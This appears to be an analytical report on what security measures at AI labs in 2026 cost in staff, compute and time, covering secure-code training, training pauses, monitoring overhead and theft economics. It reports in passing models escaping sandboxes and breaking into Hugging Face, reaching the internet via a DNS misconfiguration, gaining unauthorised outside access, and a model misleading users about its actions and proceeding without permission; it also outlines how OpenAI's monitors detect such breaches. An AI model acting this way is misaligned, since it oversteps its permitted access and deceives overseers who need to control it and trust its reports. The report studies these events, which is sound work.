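A developer also has a security reason to keep this material out of training. It includes the code of internal services and a record of their weaknesses. A model trained on it might retain some of both, which could undermine the company's efforts to contain that model. OpenAI could avoid the problem by giving the training team only the software that creates and resets the environments, and filling them with public projects.

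Human judgements recorded during defensive work may be among its most useful by-products. OpenAI's first severity ratings were too broad and varied with the agents' instructions, so staff recorded which priority they would have chosen and why. These records could help evaluate or train a model's judgement about what matters in a large codebase. Whether a model's code passes tests is a poor measure of that skill. The only use OpenAI mentions for the records is evaluating and improving its security agents.

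### Training models to write secure code

Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, wrote after the Hugging Face incident that the company was beginning to train models "specifically to write superhumanly secure code" (Brockman, in *The Defender’s Window*). He hopes this will eliminate some classes of flaws from new software, including OpenAI's own, but he gives no results.

Training a model for defensive security work is also capability work, because it gives the model a skill that customers will pay for. This training affects the pace of AI development more if the skill extends beyond security.

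There is good reason to train models specifically to write secure code. In *AuraForge*, Wang and colleagues found that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol wrote working code for 84.4% of the Python tasks, but working and secure code for only 21.5%. People who request a feature rarely mention the attacks it has to withstand, and a model that stops once the feature works will miss them. In *SecureVibe*, Wang and colleagues found that a weaker model was less than half as likely as GPT-5.6 Sol to plan effectively for these unstated risks and test for them.

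Planning and testing are useful in any program, so a model that learns them for security might become a better programmer generally. *SecureVibe* offers some evidence for this. Wang and colleagues trained Qwen 3.5 35B, an open model, on 1,648 worked examples, including 938 security-focused coding tasks, 505 ordinary ones and about 200 exercises in planning and testing for security. The model's score on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software problems mostly unrelated to security, rose from 60.9% to 65.0%.

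But better programmers produced the examples. They came from GPT-5.6 Sol, which scores 96.2% on SWE-bench Verified, and another model that scores 73.8%. A model that imitates stronger ones may improve whatever the subject of the examples is. Further results from the same project support this explanation:

- Wang and colleagues trained one version only on secure solutions. On a test of adding features to real projects, it wrote working code more often than before (62.0% of tasks, up from 58.3%) but secure code less often (9.3%, down from 13.3%). It had apparently copied its teachers' programming better than their caution.
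- They continued training the main version with rewards for secure code. Its score on SWE-bench Verified was then 63.4%, slightly lower than before.

The small model in *AuraForge* followed a similar pattern. Its scores imply that before training it wrote working code for 24 of 186 Python tasks, and that 4 of those solutions were secure. After training it wrote working code for 52, of which 11 were secure. If the secure share had stayed at one in six, about nine would have been secure. Roughly five of the seven extra secure solutions therefore came from better programming in general, and only two from an increase in the share of working solutions that were secure. The numbers are small, but training for security seems to have improved this model's programming more than its security.

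These experiments lack a comparison with ordinary practice, which Luo and colleagues provide. They trained copies of another open model, Qwen3-32B, on about 4,000 recorded attempts at either security repairs or general tasks in a terminal, a text window for controlling a computer. They then tested both copies on Terminal-Bench, a set of 80 varied terminal tasks.

| Training | Terminal-Bench | Luo and colleagues' test of security repairs |
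|---|---|---|
| None | 12.5% | 5.3% |
| General terminal tasks | 27.5% | 21.7% |
| Security repairs | 28.8% | 35.8% |

Security practice more than doubled the Terminal-Bench score, but the middle row weakens the case for a large spillover, since the difference between 27.5% and 28.8% is only one task out of 80. Four of the 13 additional tasks that the model solved after security practice were also security tasks. A version trained on about 3,000 security examples scored higher, at 31.3%, so adding more examples didn't improve the Terminal-Bench score.

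The most likely explanation is that the model needed practice at working through long tasks. After training, it took about 58 steps per task instead of 16 and tested its repairs before submitting them. Training on general tasks appears to build this skill about as well as training on security tasks. Adding security tasks should therefore bring little general benefit to a lab that already has plenty of good coding tasks, but it could help a lab that is short of tasks a good deal.

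Security training doesn't always help with other skills. The *Llama-3.1-FoundationAI-SecurityLLM-Reasoning-8B Technical Report* (2026) describes a small model specialised in security whose general abilities stayed about the same. The model scored 43.3% on one mathematics test, against 43.6% for the comparison model, and 82.3% against 84.8% on an easier one.

All of these models are much weaker than the best ones, and several were trained to imitate stronger models. That imitation appears to be the largest source of the gains, but a frontier developer has no model much stronger than its own to imitate. Frontier models have also already had far more training in coding. The improvements in these studies therefore probably overstate what OpenAI would gain from training a frontier model to write secure code.

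### Does general progress produce security skill?

Anthropic describes an effect in the opposite direction, from general capability to security skill. It calls Mythos Preview's strength in cybersecurity "a direct result of that broader capability", because a model that can understand and modify complex software can also find and fix its flaws. In Anthropic's technical account, *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview’s cybersecurity capabilities*, Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026) describe a general-purpose model that is "strikingly capable" at security tasks. Rathod (2026) reports in a summary that they hadn't explicitly trained it for these tasks, and quotes them as attributing the skill to "general improvements in code, reasoning, and autonomy".

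If that is right, the correlation between security skill and general skill is weak evidence about whether defensive work advances AI, because the general progress came first and gave security teams a better tool.

Outsiders have confirmed parts of the claim about Mythos Preview's cyber skill. The UK's AI Security Institute found it a step up from earlier models, whose cyber capabilities were already improving quickly. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped* collected about fifteen benchmarks and found a major advance in exploiting known flaws, but less clear evidence of an advance in discovering new ones. Neither result can show where the skill came from, because that would require knowing which tasks Anthropic used in training. Even debugging exercises that nobody labelled as security training can teach a model a lot about security.

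OpenAI's score on security puzzles also rose quickly, from 27% with GPT-5 in August 2025 to 76% with GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, a coding model, in November, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Enhances Defensive Models to Mitigate Cyber-Threats*. This fits the idea that better programming skill improves security skill, but OpenAI could also have added security training in those three months.

The experiment by Luo and colleagues is better evidence than either company's record, because it varied the training data but kept the starting model the same. Training on general terminal tasks raised the score on security repairs from 5.3% to 21.7%, a gain more than half as large as the one from security training.

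*Cyber-Zero* (2025) seems to contradict this. It tested a 32-billion-parameter model specialised in software engineering, with no security training, on three sets of security puzzles. The model solved 12.7% of the puzzles on average, while a general model of the same size and family solved 23.2%. A smaller software engineering model solved none. *Training Language Model Agents to Find Vulnerabilities with CTF-Dojo* (2025) also concludes that training centred on code doesn't transfer effectively to security.

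But the smaller model failed largely because it no longer followed instructions properly, a sign that its training had been too narrow. The specialised models also started from a different version of the family than the general ones, which may account for some of the gap. In another model family, *Cyber-Zero* found that the average score rose from 13.3% at 8 billion weights to 22.0% at 32 billion, again without security training. Broad improvement helped with security, while training a model heavily on one type of software task could make it worse at security. Mythos Preview improved across the board, so it more closely resembles the first case.

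General progress in AI has improved models' ability to write secure code much less than their ability to find flaws. Anthropic expects the capabilities behind Mythos Preview to help produce new software "with far fewer security bugs". But GPT-5.6 Sol's results in *AuraForge* show that a model that programs very well can still write insecure code when nobody asks for security. Training can correct this, and the main benefit to the lab is safer code.

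Because security skill depends on general skill, defenders have an interest in general progress. OpenAI argues that defenders have a head start because they can use frontier models before attackers have anything as good. Brockman estimated that open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, were only a few months behind frontier models in security skill. A security team that relies on this lead needs its company's next general model to arrive on time. OpenAI hasn't said that it develops models faster for this reason, and in August it slowed training partly for security reasons.

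## Staff, computing power and time taken from capability work

Security work can slow a developer's progress even when training never stops. An engineer who spends a month tightening access to a cluster can't spend that month making training runs faster. The opportunity cost of her time is the value of the work she would otherwise have done, which can differ widely from her salary. The lab loses far more than a month's pay if she would have found a fault that was wasting 5% of the cluster, but research loses almost nothing if she would have redesigned a settings page.

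A company can often avoid such a choice by hiring. Hiring is harder here because few people understand both large AI clusters and the methods of professional attackers, and training more takes years.

### When every lab hires at once

A bigger research budget may buy less than it seems to, because part of the increase goes to people who were already doing research. Most R&D spending goes on salaries, and the supply of scientists responds only weakly to higher pay. In *Does Government R&D Policy Mainly Benefit Scientists and Engineers?* (1998), the economist Austan Goolsbee used survey data on American earnings and found that government R&D spending raised scientists' pay significantly, particularly in fields close to defence such as physics and aeronautical engineering. He concluded that estimates that ignore this rise in pay may overstate the effectiveness of R&D policy by 30% to 50%.

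The same reasoning applies to a security budget:

*growth in security work = (1 + growth in spending) ÷ (1 + growth in pay) − 1*

Suppose three labs each spend $100 million a year on security engineers, all three raise their budgets by 20%, and only 5% more qualified engineers are available. Pay per engineer then rises by about 14%, and the labs get 5% more work for 20% more money. A lab that raised its budget alone could get more than 5% by hiring engineers from the other two, but their security work would fall by the same amount.

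Goolsbee also argued that higher pay crowds out research at firms that receive no government money, since they have to match the market rate. Security hiring could affect training teams in a similar way. Someone who can build a secure system for scheduling jobs can often build a fast one, so higher pay for security work makes it more expensive to keep the people who build fast systems. Hiring a security engineer from a bank takes very little away from AI development, but transferring one from the lab's own infrastructure team directly slows the lab's training work.

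The comparison is limited because government research money can affect the job market for a whole profession, whereas a few AI labs employ a tiny share of the world's security engineers. The labs could plausibly have a large effect on pay only for the small group who already know how AI clusters work. Labs can also replace some of this labour with their own models. Brockman wrote that models now sort almost all of OpenAI's initial security alerts before a person sees them. But this uses computing power, which is also scarce. Brockman called allocating computing power the hardest problem at OpenAI on a Bloomberg podcast in September, according to Exame's *'Precisamos levar os riscos a sério'* (2026).

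Hiring is also slow. When Anthropic and OpenAI wanted better security within weeks in 2026, both moved people they already employed.

### Anthropic's reassignment in April

Anthropic acted first, redirecting roughly 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy as part of the security effort that began in early April. Some researchers temporarily left pretraining or reinforcement learning to work on safeguards and security, and product teams stopped developing most new features. By early summer, most teams had met the conditions for returning to their usual work.

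Anthropic began the reassignment in April, about three months before it started investigating the incidents it disclosed in July, in which its models had gained unauthorised access to outside systems during tests. Some press coverage gives the impression that the reassignment came later. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* describes it alongside the measures Anthropic took after the disclosure, while Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks*, gives the correct month. The order matters because a company may spend heavily on security after a public embarrassment mainly to repair its reputation. In April, Anthropic was acting on its own judgement that its exposure was growing faster than its defences.

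If 150 engineers worked on this for two to three months, the total was between 25 and 38 engineer-years. Capability work lost much less than that to security. Product engineers mostly build what customers use, so their absence delays features more than it delays the next model. The work also covered reliability and privacy, which this report does not count as security. If half of the time went to security, and a tenth of what these engineers normally do helps training, the loss would be between one and two engineer-years. Both fractions are invented, but even much larger ones would give a loss well below the full 25 to 38 engineer-years.

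The researchers matter more, and Anthropic hasn't said how many moved. Five researchers away for ten weeks would be about one researcher-year, and 50 would be nearly ten. The missing product features could also hurt capability indirectly if they reduced sales and left less money for the next training run.

Anthropic paused some training after the July incidents. Nolan writes that the company paused training of unreleased models for several weeks, but the pause covered only the higher-risk environments, so it was narrower than some reports suggest. Anthropic could have kept training in the other environments, in which case it lost some variety in its training but little time. Anthropic told Axios that the pauses gave it time to deploy real-time monitoring and harden its sandboxes. Both are containment measures, so nearly all of this delay counts as time taken by security work.

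### OpenAI's pauses from July to September

OpenAI stopped more of its work, and for longer. Immediately after its models broke into Hugging Face in July, OpenAI stopped running frontier models in its research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools with internet access. It soon restored a more limited way to execute code, then checked each workload before letting it resume. At the Black Hat security conference in early August, OpenAI staff said the company was slowing testing while it upgraded its security, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026).

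On 18 August OpenAI disclosed the two-week pause in reinforcement learning on the latest models it meant to deploy. It did not restart its largest planned reinforcement learning run until 28 August, according to its September post *Path to Astra*. The company wrote that meeting the new security standards had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research". It had not yet restarted many workloads involving Astra, its next model. It was moving safety and alignment work into the secured environments before other research, although the security upgrade evidently delayed alignment researchers too.

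OpenAI also moved staff, but accounts differ on how much of their time they gave. Reuters, in a story carried by The Indian Express, cited one unnamed person as saying that the product executive Thibault Sottiaux reassigned a quarter of OpenAI's production engineers to security infrastructure in August. TechRadar's *'Traditional cyber defenses alone are no longer sufficient'* describes an earlier effort, probably the same one, in which OpenAI asked a quarter of its developers to "set aside some time" for finding and fixing weaknesses. If a quarter of the engineers worked on security full-time, OpenAI lost 25% of its production engineering for as long as the effort lasted, but if each of them gave one day a week, it lost 5%. Exame reports that Brockman said on the podcast that OpenAI had slowed several runs and put many of its processes through a very painful readjustment, which doesn't settle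 how much time the engineers gave.

A two-week pause in training may delay the next model by less than two weeks, because the chips can do other work in the meantime. Suppose a lab had reserved 20,000 chips for the paused work. Over two weeks, they provide about 6.7 million chip-hours. If a quarter of the chips stand idle and the rest do work that is 80% as valuable, the lab loses the equivalent of 40% of those hours, or about 2.7 million. OpenAI continued smaller-scale training and evaluations while its largest run was on hold. But a pause can also delay later work if researchers need the results of one run to design the next.

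OpenAI paused training again in September, after a model exploited a misconfiguration in DNS, the system that turns internet names into addresses, and reached the live internet during a training run. According to Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training*, the company's monitoring flagged the breach within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later. Catching the model quickly may have limited the damage. OpenAI still paused training on its most capable models, according to a Wall Street Journal passage quoted in thezvi's *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*.

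OpenAI doesn't appear to have announced when all of this training resumed. At least some of its strongest models were active in its research systems again by 18 November, when OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) described teams of them continuously trying to escape the company's containment. OpenAI also wrote there that it considers it responsible to train frontier models without live internet access, and that its new safety requirements "slow the pace of model releases".

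Earlier in November, after Reuters asked for comment on its story, OpenAI announced plans for another internal security sprint. It is bringing in researchers from Cathedral Systems, a security startup, for the sprint and raising its rewards for outsiders who report flaws. Rewards for critical findings will more than quadruple, according to the announcement as quoted in Mediafax's *OpenAI, avertizată ani la rând de propriii angajați. Problemele de securitate dezvăluite*. Outside help spares OpenAI's own engineers some of the work. But if skilled researchers can't easily find more flaws, part of the extra money will pay for flaws they would have reported anyway, much as in Goolsbee's study.

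### What a 20% monitoring overhead costs

Monitoring uses computing power for as long as a lab keeps it running. OpenAI's system starts with detectors that inspect a model's internal activity at every token it produces. They pass suspicious activity to automated investigators, which use much more computing power. OpenAI estimates the cost at roughly 20% of the inference compute it monitors, where inference means running a model to produce output. A simplified version of the calculation is:

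*overhead = cost of detectors + share escalated × relative cost of an investigation*

Suppose the detectors use 2% as much computing power as the inference they check, they escalate 3% of that inference, and each investigation uses six times as much computing power as the activity it examines. The overhead is then 2% + 3% × 6, or 20%. If better detectors escalated half as much, it would fall to 11%. These inputs are invented, but OpenAI reports that the overhead varies substantially between workloads.

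It is easy to mistake the 20% for a fifth of all OpenAI's computing power. The company didn't say what share of its computing it monitors, as The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring* points out. If a lab has a fixed number of chips, and *s* is the share of its other work that consists of monitored inference, then

*useful work lost = 1 − 1 ÷ (1 + 0.2 × s)*

| Monitored share of other work (*s*) | Useful work lost | Length of a project that would otherwise take 30 days |
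|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2.0% | 30.6 days |
| 30% | 5.7% | 31.8 days |
| 60% | 10.7% | 33.6 days |
| 100% | 16.7% | 36 days |

A single training run can lose a far larger share of its computing power to monitoring than the lab as a whole does. In reinforcement learning, generating attempts at a task counts as inference, but updating the weights doesn't. If generation takes 60% of a run's computing power and the lab monitors all of it, a 30-day run on the same chips takes 33.6 days. If that run makes up a sixth of the lab's other work and the lab monitors nothing else, *s* is 10% for the whole lab, and the lab loses only 2% of its computing power.

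OpenAI probably monitors a larger share of its models' activity now than it did in August. The rule then covered training and evaluations with tools for models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol, and all tool use by Astra. By late October it also covered internal use of Codex, according to Business Today, and in November OpenAI described monitoring in most internal and external settings. A spokesperson had said in August that the cost reflected internal research and that customers wouldn't pay for it. The 20% estimate also dates from August, so it may not apply to monitoring customers' use.

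Alerts also interrupt work. If the system reports a likely violation of a critical security boundary, OpenAI's teams are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. A run stopped by a false alarm for four hours every week would lose 2.4% of its time, more than the whole lab loses in the table's first row.

On the other hand, monitoring could prevent a much longer interruption. OpenAI replayed the recorded activity from the Hugging Face incident with the new system running. The system alerted the security team about 30 minutes after the agents left their sandbox, more than 30 hours before they broke into Hugging Face. If OpenAI had used the system in July, it might have avoided some of the delays that followed. But a replay is an easy test, because the engineers already knew what had happened.

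### Security and alignment in the same pause

OpenAI slowed down for more than one reason. It told reporters that the new safeguards were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically", according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026), and also cited the risk from Astra's hacking ability. During the pause, it hardened its research environments and extended its monitoring, and it also required stronger evidence of alignment.

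It makes little sense to assign some of the 14 days to security and the rest to alignment, because different teams can work at the same time. If both have to finish before training restarts, then

*length of pause = whichever takes longer, the security work or the alignment work*

Security work could account for anything from none to all of OpenAI's two-week pause, depending on how long the alignment work took. If the security work took 14 days and the alignment work 10, security added four days to the pause, but with those durations reversed it added none. Security probably added some time, given the monitoring and hardening that OpenAI describes.

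OpenAI held back its largest run partly to validate its safeguards and partly to study the model's behaviour and gather more evidence of alignment. In late September it cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had done worse than its predecessor on alignment tests. The model sometimes misled users about what it had done and went ahead with tasks without asking permission. OpenAI told the Wall Street Journal that the September training pause hadn't affected this model, and that it hoped to use the same base model for further training. Security work therefore didn't cause the cancellation, and OpenAI may still benefit from much of the computing power it used on the model.

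When a lab pauses training runs until a security upgrade is finished, moving engineers from capability work to the upgrade may speed up capability research. Amelia Glaese, OpenAI's vice president of research and safety, said that until training runs meet the new requirements, "people are unable to proceed with their workloads", according to Business Today's *OpenAI to tighten AI safety rules after AI agents hacked startup*. Suppose the upgrade needs 200 engineer-weeks. With 50 engineers, it takes four weeks. If the lab adds 50 more from capability teams, it takes two, provided the work divides neatly. Those teams lose 100 engineer-weeks, but every researcher waiting for the upgrade gets back to work two weeks earlier.

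The next table separates temporary demands on staff, computing power and time from lasting ones. Its last row refers to OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, which argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run.

| Measure | How long it lasts | Is it a cost of security? |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's reassignment | April to early summer for most teams | Partly; it also covered reliability, privacy and safeguards |
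| Anthropic's pause of higher-risk environments | Several weeks, longer for some | Almost entirely |
| OpenAI's reassignment | Began in August; another sprint planned | Yes |
| OpenAI's two-week pause | Two weeks | Unclear, probably in part |
| Hold on OpenAI's largest run | Until 28 August | In part; alignment was also a reason |
| OpenAI's September pause | No announced end date | Mostly |
| Cancelled release of GPT-6.1 Astra | One release | No |
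| OpenAI's monitoring | Continuing | Yes, when OpenAI uses it to catch and stop a model |
| Training without live internet access | Continuing | Yes |
| Safety documentation for training runs | Continuing, if OpenAI adopts it | Partly |

A small but ongoing loss of work can eventually exceed a more noticeable temporary one. If monitoring reduces a lab's useful work by 5.7%, the lab loses as much work in about eight months as it would in a complete two-week halt. At 2%, this takes almost two years. Temporary losses can also recur. OpenAI announced its next sprint about three months after the August reassignment, and if a company pulls engineers away every three months, the loss is effectively ongoing.

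### Does competition rule out such trade-offs?

Will DePue, a former OpenAI researcher who left in April 2026, wrote on X that AI leaders "can't sacrifice velocity for security", even when the threat comes from their country's greatest adversaries. Reuters reporting carried by The Indian Express gives his claim some support. Five people familiar with the matter said that some staff had raised security concerns with OpenAI's leaders since before ChatGPT's launch in late 2022. The five said that some of these staff came away thinking management cared more about keeping up with competitors such as Google and Anthropic. Three people said that OpenAI hadn't regularly reviewed the security of its internal tools, including its sandboxes.

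Elana Widmann, an OpenAI spokesperson, replied that the company invests heavily in security and that its recent actions "show that program doing its job". OpenAI added that it now regularly reviews its internal tools.

Both companies gave up staff time and training time for security in 2026, so DePue's claim is wrong if taken literally. A weaker version is more plausible: competition keeps a lab from diverting resources to security until the danger is hard to ignore. OpenAI slowed down after a highly publicized break-in, and according to Fortune this was the first time the company had paused any part of development over safety. Anthropic's reassignment of staff in April is better evidence against DePue, since no public incident forced it. But the only staff number Anthropic gave was for product engineers, and moving them did little to slow the development of better models.

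How far a pause sets a lab back also depends on whether its rivals pause. If a lab is two months ahead of its nearest rival, a two-week pause uses up almost a quarter of that lead, unless the rival pauses for just as long. Anthropic justified retreating in February from a pledge to pause by arguing that the world becomes less safe if one lab stops while its rivals continue, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI is slowing down its next model over ‘critical’ cyber risk*.

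The two companies' pauses in August probably overlapped, so each would have lost less ground to the other. They don't seem to have planned the overlap. Days before OpenAI announced its pause, Anthropic had argued that its safeguards were strong enough for it to continue, and it disclosed its own pause only at the end of the month.

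## Protection against theft and the incentive to invest

A lab that pauses gives up part of its lead, and a lead is worth less when rivals can steal the lab's model. Security could therefore change how much companies and states invest in AI by changing appropriability, the degree to which a developer can keep the gains from its own research.

### Why information is hard to own

*Economic Welfare and the Allocation of Resources for Invention* (Arrow, 1962) gives the classic account of how copying weakens the incentive to invest in research. A discovery that may have taken years can be copied for almost nothing, so an inventor who sells it to one customer risks losing all the others, because that customer can pass on copies. If she only uses it herself, the use still reveals at least part of it, and employees who change jobs spread it further. Patents help only partly, because nobody can say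 exactly where one idea stops and the next begins. Companies therefore do less research than would be best for society. Arrow thought the riskiness of research added to this shortfall, and he expected the shortfall to be worst in basic research, which is useful mainly to other researchers.

Model weights are also far cheaper to copy than to produce. But a developer can sell a model's answers without handing over the weights, so it is in a better position than Arrow's inventor as long as nobody steals them. Security protects the developer's investment in the weights roughly as a patent protects a company's investment in a drug.

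Arrow also pointed out that when a company keeps its results to itself, it makes research in general less efficient, because each project should build on everything researchers already know. Protection can encourage one developer to invest while slowing down the others.

### The argument that security encourages racing

Some people who worry about AI risk have turned this reasoning into a doubt about securing labs. Their argument has four steps:

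1. If rivals can steal a model's weights, a lead ends as soon as they do.
2. Better security makes theft rarer or slower, so leads last longer.
3. A longer lead brings more profit or a greater military advantage.
4. Developers and states therefore invest more in getting ahead, and may race harder.

*Hot Take*, a short forum post, compares two imagined extremes. If anyone could easily steal any model, training one would bring no profit or strategic advantage, and only a philanthropist would pay for it. If theft were impossible, whoever first built artificial general intelligence (AI that matches people at most intellectual work) could dominate everyone else, so the incentive to race would be huge. The author infers that even small improvements in security make racing more attractive. The post leaves out misuse, and the author concedes that the case for security is much stronger for readers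 who mainly fear misuse.

The extremes don't show how much any particular improvement matters, but a simple model gives some idea. Suppose rivals would need *T* months to catch up without stealing anything, and that in each month they have a chance *q* of stealing the weights, which ends the lead at the end of that month. Then

*expected length of lead = (1 − (1 − q)ᵀ) ÷ q*

The table uses invented figures and compares a 10% monthly chance of theft with a 2% chance.

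| Time rivals need without theft | Expected lead at 10% | Expected lead at 2% | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 2.7 months | 2.9 months | 9% |
| 12 months | 7.2 months | 10.8 months | 50% |
| 24 months | 9.2 months | 19.2 months | 109% |

The same improvement in security more than doubles the expected lead when rivals are two years behind, but barely changes it when they are three months behind. Rivals can also catch up without theft by hiring a lab's staff, reading what it publishes, or using distillation, which means training a model on another model's outputs. A rival can do this as an ordinary paying customer, however well the lab guards the weights. Brockman's estimate that open-weight models trail the frontier by only a few months in security skill suggests that the first row is closest to present conditions, at least for that skill. Leads would last longer if labs also hid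 their training methods, though this burdens their own researchers more.

The argument also has trouble explaining why anyone invests now, which *Hot Take* admits is puzzling. Several governments could probably steal a frontier model, yet investors gave OpenAI $40 billion in a single funding round. This is likely because the most capable thieves don't compete for the same customers. An intelligence agency could use a stolen model itself, but few American companies would buy access to it, and the agency would need many chips to serve them. Stolen weights also become outdated when the lab releases its next model. Investors may therefore lose little from a theft that their government would consider a disaster.

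Commercial and military incentives may depend on different levels of security. A company's profits depend mostly on stopping criminals and industrial spies, which RAND associates with security level 3 (SL3). One state's lead over another depends on stopping the rival's spies, which takes SL4 or SL5. Security beyond SL3 might therefore do little for commercial investment but could make a lead considerably more valuable to a government.

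For states, better security also makes it worse to lose the race to build a powerful model. Suppose that such a model is worth 100 to a state that has it alone, 50 to each of two states that both have it, and nothing to a state without it. If the loser can always steal a copy, both end up with 50 and neither has a reason to come first. If theft succeeds half the time, the winner can expect 75 and the loser 25. If theft is impossible, the winner gets 100 and the loser gets nothing. Better security at American labs would give China more reason to invest in its own models, because it could no longer count on copying American ones. The effect depends on the Chinese government noticing the improvement and believing in it, and is small if China is already investing as much as it can.

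### Theft as a cause of racing

The best-known case for securing AI labs rests on nearly the opposite prediction. In *Situational Awareness* (2024), Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, worried most that China would steal a model capable of automating AI research just as such models began to improve AI very quickly. China could then use it to improve its own AI just as fast. America would lose its lead, and both countries would skip safety precautions to stay ahead. He thought a lead of one or two years would leave a reasonable margin for safety, such as six extra months for alignment research, but a lead of one or two months would leave none.

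The two predictions concern different periods, so both could be right. Secure weights may encourage states to invest more before anyone has a very powerful model, and then give the winner more time once it has one. Which effect matters more depends largely on how hard the rival would try anyway. If China is going to race whatever American labs do, security does little to motivate it further and still keeps it from stealing a finished model.

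Aschenbrenner didn't expect labs to fix the problem on their own, because a lab that accepted a 10% slowdown to improve security might fall behind its competitors. He argued that the country would still gain if every lab accepted the slowdown, since American research at 90% speed with its results kept secret was clearly better than full-speed research whose results rivals obtained immediately.

He wrote that the labs had the security of an ordinary start-up, with thousands of people able to see the most important secrets. The emergency work at Anthropic and OpenAI in 2026 has changed at least part of that. He also predicted that the labs would leak key breakthroughs to China within 12 to 24 months. That period ended in mid-2026, and outsiders can't easily tell whether he was right, because successful spies leave little public evidence.

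### Can a secure leader afford to slow down?

A developer that doesn't fear theft could spend part of its lead on caution. Arrow gave a reason to think it might at least try less hard. Suppose an invention would let its owner earn $100 million a year. A newcomer gains the full $100 million. A monopolist that already earns $60 million from an older product gains only $40 million, because the new product replaces the old one:

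*monopolist's incentive = profit after the invention − profit before it*

But Arrow's monopolist has no rivals who can invent anything. Arrow classed a company that is only temporarily ahead, in an industry where others can also invent, as closer to a competitive firm. Frontier AI is that kind of industry. A lab two months ahead of several others still has to hurry, however well it guards its weights, while a lab two years ahead might not. Even then, security only makes it easier to slow down. The lab's leaders still have to want to slow down, and they could just as well use a secure lead to increase their profits.

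### What trade-secret laws did to research

Nobody appears to have tested the racing argument on AI labs, but economists have studied what happens when the law gives companies better protection for their secrets. American states began adopting the Uniform Trade Secrets Act in the early 1980s. The act defines a trade secret and sets out what a company can do if someone takes one. *Law and Innovation* (Png, 2017) compared R&D under stronger and weaker protection between 1979 and 1998, which was possible because states adopted the act at different times and it strengthened protection by different amounts. For the average company in each industry, the act was associated with 3.2% more R&D in pharmaceuticals and 3.1% more in computers and office equipment, but no significant change in soaps or industrial machinery. Png found the increase among larger companies and those in high-tech industries,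 and a frontier developer is both large and high-tech.

Contigiani, Hsu and Barankay (2018), in *Trade secrets and innovation*, studied the "inevitable disclosure" doctrine, which is harder on employees. It lets a judge temporarily stop someone from taking a job that she couldn't do without using her old employer's secrets. The turning point was a lawsuit by PepsiCo against William Redmond, a sports drink manager who was leaving for Quaker, a competitor. The court kept him out of the job for about five months, even though he had never agreed not to join a competitor and had promised Quaker not to reveal other companies' secrets.

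Contigiani and colleagues followed 353,889 inventors between 1976 and 2003. They compared inventors in states whose courts had accepted the doctrine with inventors elsewhere, before and after the rulings, and counted their patents, giving more weight to those that later patents cited. The weighted count per inventor fell by 4% to 6% two to four years after a ruling. After five years the estimate was no longer statistically significant, partly because fewer inventors remained in the data. When Illinois, where PepsiCo sued, was compared with seven other Midwestern states, the count fell by about 7%. The estimated fall for whole states was about 25 percentage points, but is much less precise.

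Better protection thus seems to raise research in one study and lower it in the other, partly because Png measured what companies spent, while Contigiani and colleagues measured what inventors patented. A company has to publish an invention to patent it, so if secrecy becomes safer, the company can do more research and patent less of it. In a companion paper, *Secrecy and Patents*, Png found that the same act that was associated with higher R&D was also associated with 38.6% fewer patents after one year, though the drop was smaller later.

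A switch from patents to secrecy probably doesn't explain all of the decline that Contigiani and colleagues found. They looked separately at products with few components, such as chemicals, where a company that gives up one patent may lose most of its legal protection. Citations per patent still fell by about 5% for these products. They prefer the explanation that inventors had less reason to do impressive work once they couldn't use it to get a better job with a competitor. In support, they found that inventors of such products shifted towards patents with uses in a wider range of fields, perhaps to attract employers outside their own industry. They found no evidence that inventors had started combining ideas in less original ways, though they admit they couldn't test the explanations sharply.

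Citations per patent barely changed for products with many components, a group that includes computers. This group is the closest to AI, so the fall of 4% to 6% may not be a good guide to what would happen at an AI lab.

The two laws also resemble different parts of lab security. Png's study is the better comparison for securing weights, which protects an asset and leaves employees free to change jobs. The court doctrine is more like the measures Aschenbrenner proposed for research staff, such as constant monitoring and much less freedom to leave. Contigiani and colleagues list California, where OpenAI and Anthropic are based, among the states that rejected the doctrine. Labs there can guard their weights but have less power to stop engineers from taking what they know to a competitor.

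If Png's figure carried over to AI, the effect would be small. For a lab whose research budget doubles every year, an extra 3% means reaching any given budget about two weeks sooner, which is the length of OpenAI's August pause. A bigger budget also doesn't improve a model by the same proportion. The true effect could be larger, because trade-secret law mostly punishes thieves afterwards and does nothing to stop foreign intelligence agencies, whereas SL5 is meant to keep them out. It could also be smaller, because labs already invest heavily despite imperfect security.

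Secrecy may also put some investors off. Castellaneta, Conti and Kacperczyk, who studied the same act and the prices buyers pay for companies, say that better protection makes a company's secrets more valuable but leaves buyers with less information, so they may offer less. An investor who can't inspect a lab's methods faces the same uncertainty.

### One developer's progress and the field's

When every company protects its secrets better, each may invest more but learn less from the others. Wang (2023) used the spread of the Uniform Trade Secrets Act to measure this loss of learning. Technology spillovers from companies in states with the act were 27% to 51% lower, and fewer inventors moved.

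Methods are especially easy to hide because a competitor can buy a product and take it apart but never sees the process that made it. In *Visibility of Technology and Cumulative Innovation*, Ganglmair and Reimers (2024) found that stronger protection disproportionately reduced patents on processes, and their simulations suggest that the lost disclosure can seriously harm later innovation. A lab's training methods are hidden in the same way, since customers see a model's answers but not how the lab trained it.

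A rough calculation shows how the two effects compare. Suppose a lab does 3% more research of its own and learns 27% less from others, and that its usable knowledge is the sum of the two. If 90% of that knowledge comes from its own research, the gain and the loss cancel out. If 70% does, the lab ends up with 6% less usable knowledge. On these figures, labs that get more than a tenth of their knowledge from each other would slow down if they all guarded their ideas more closely.

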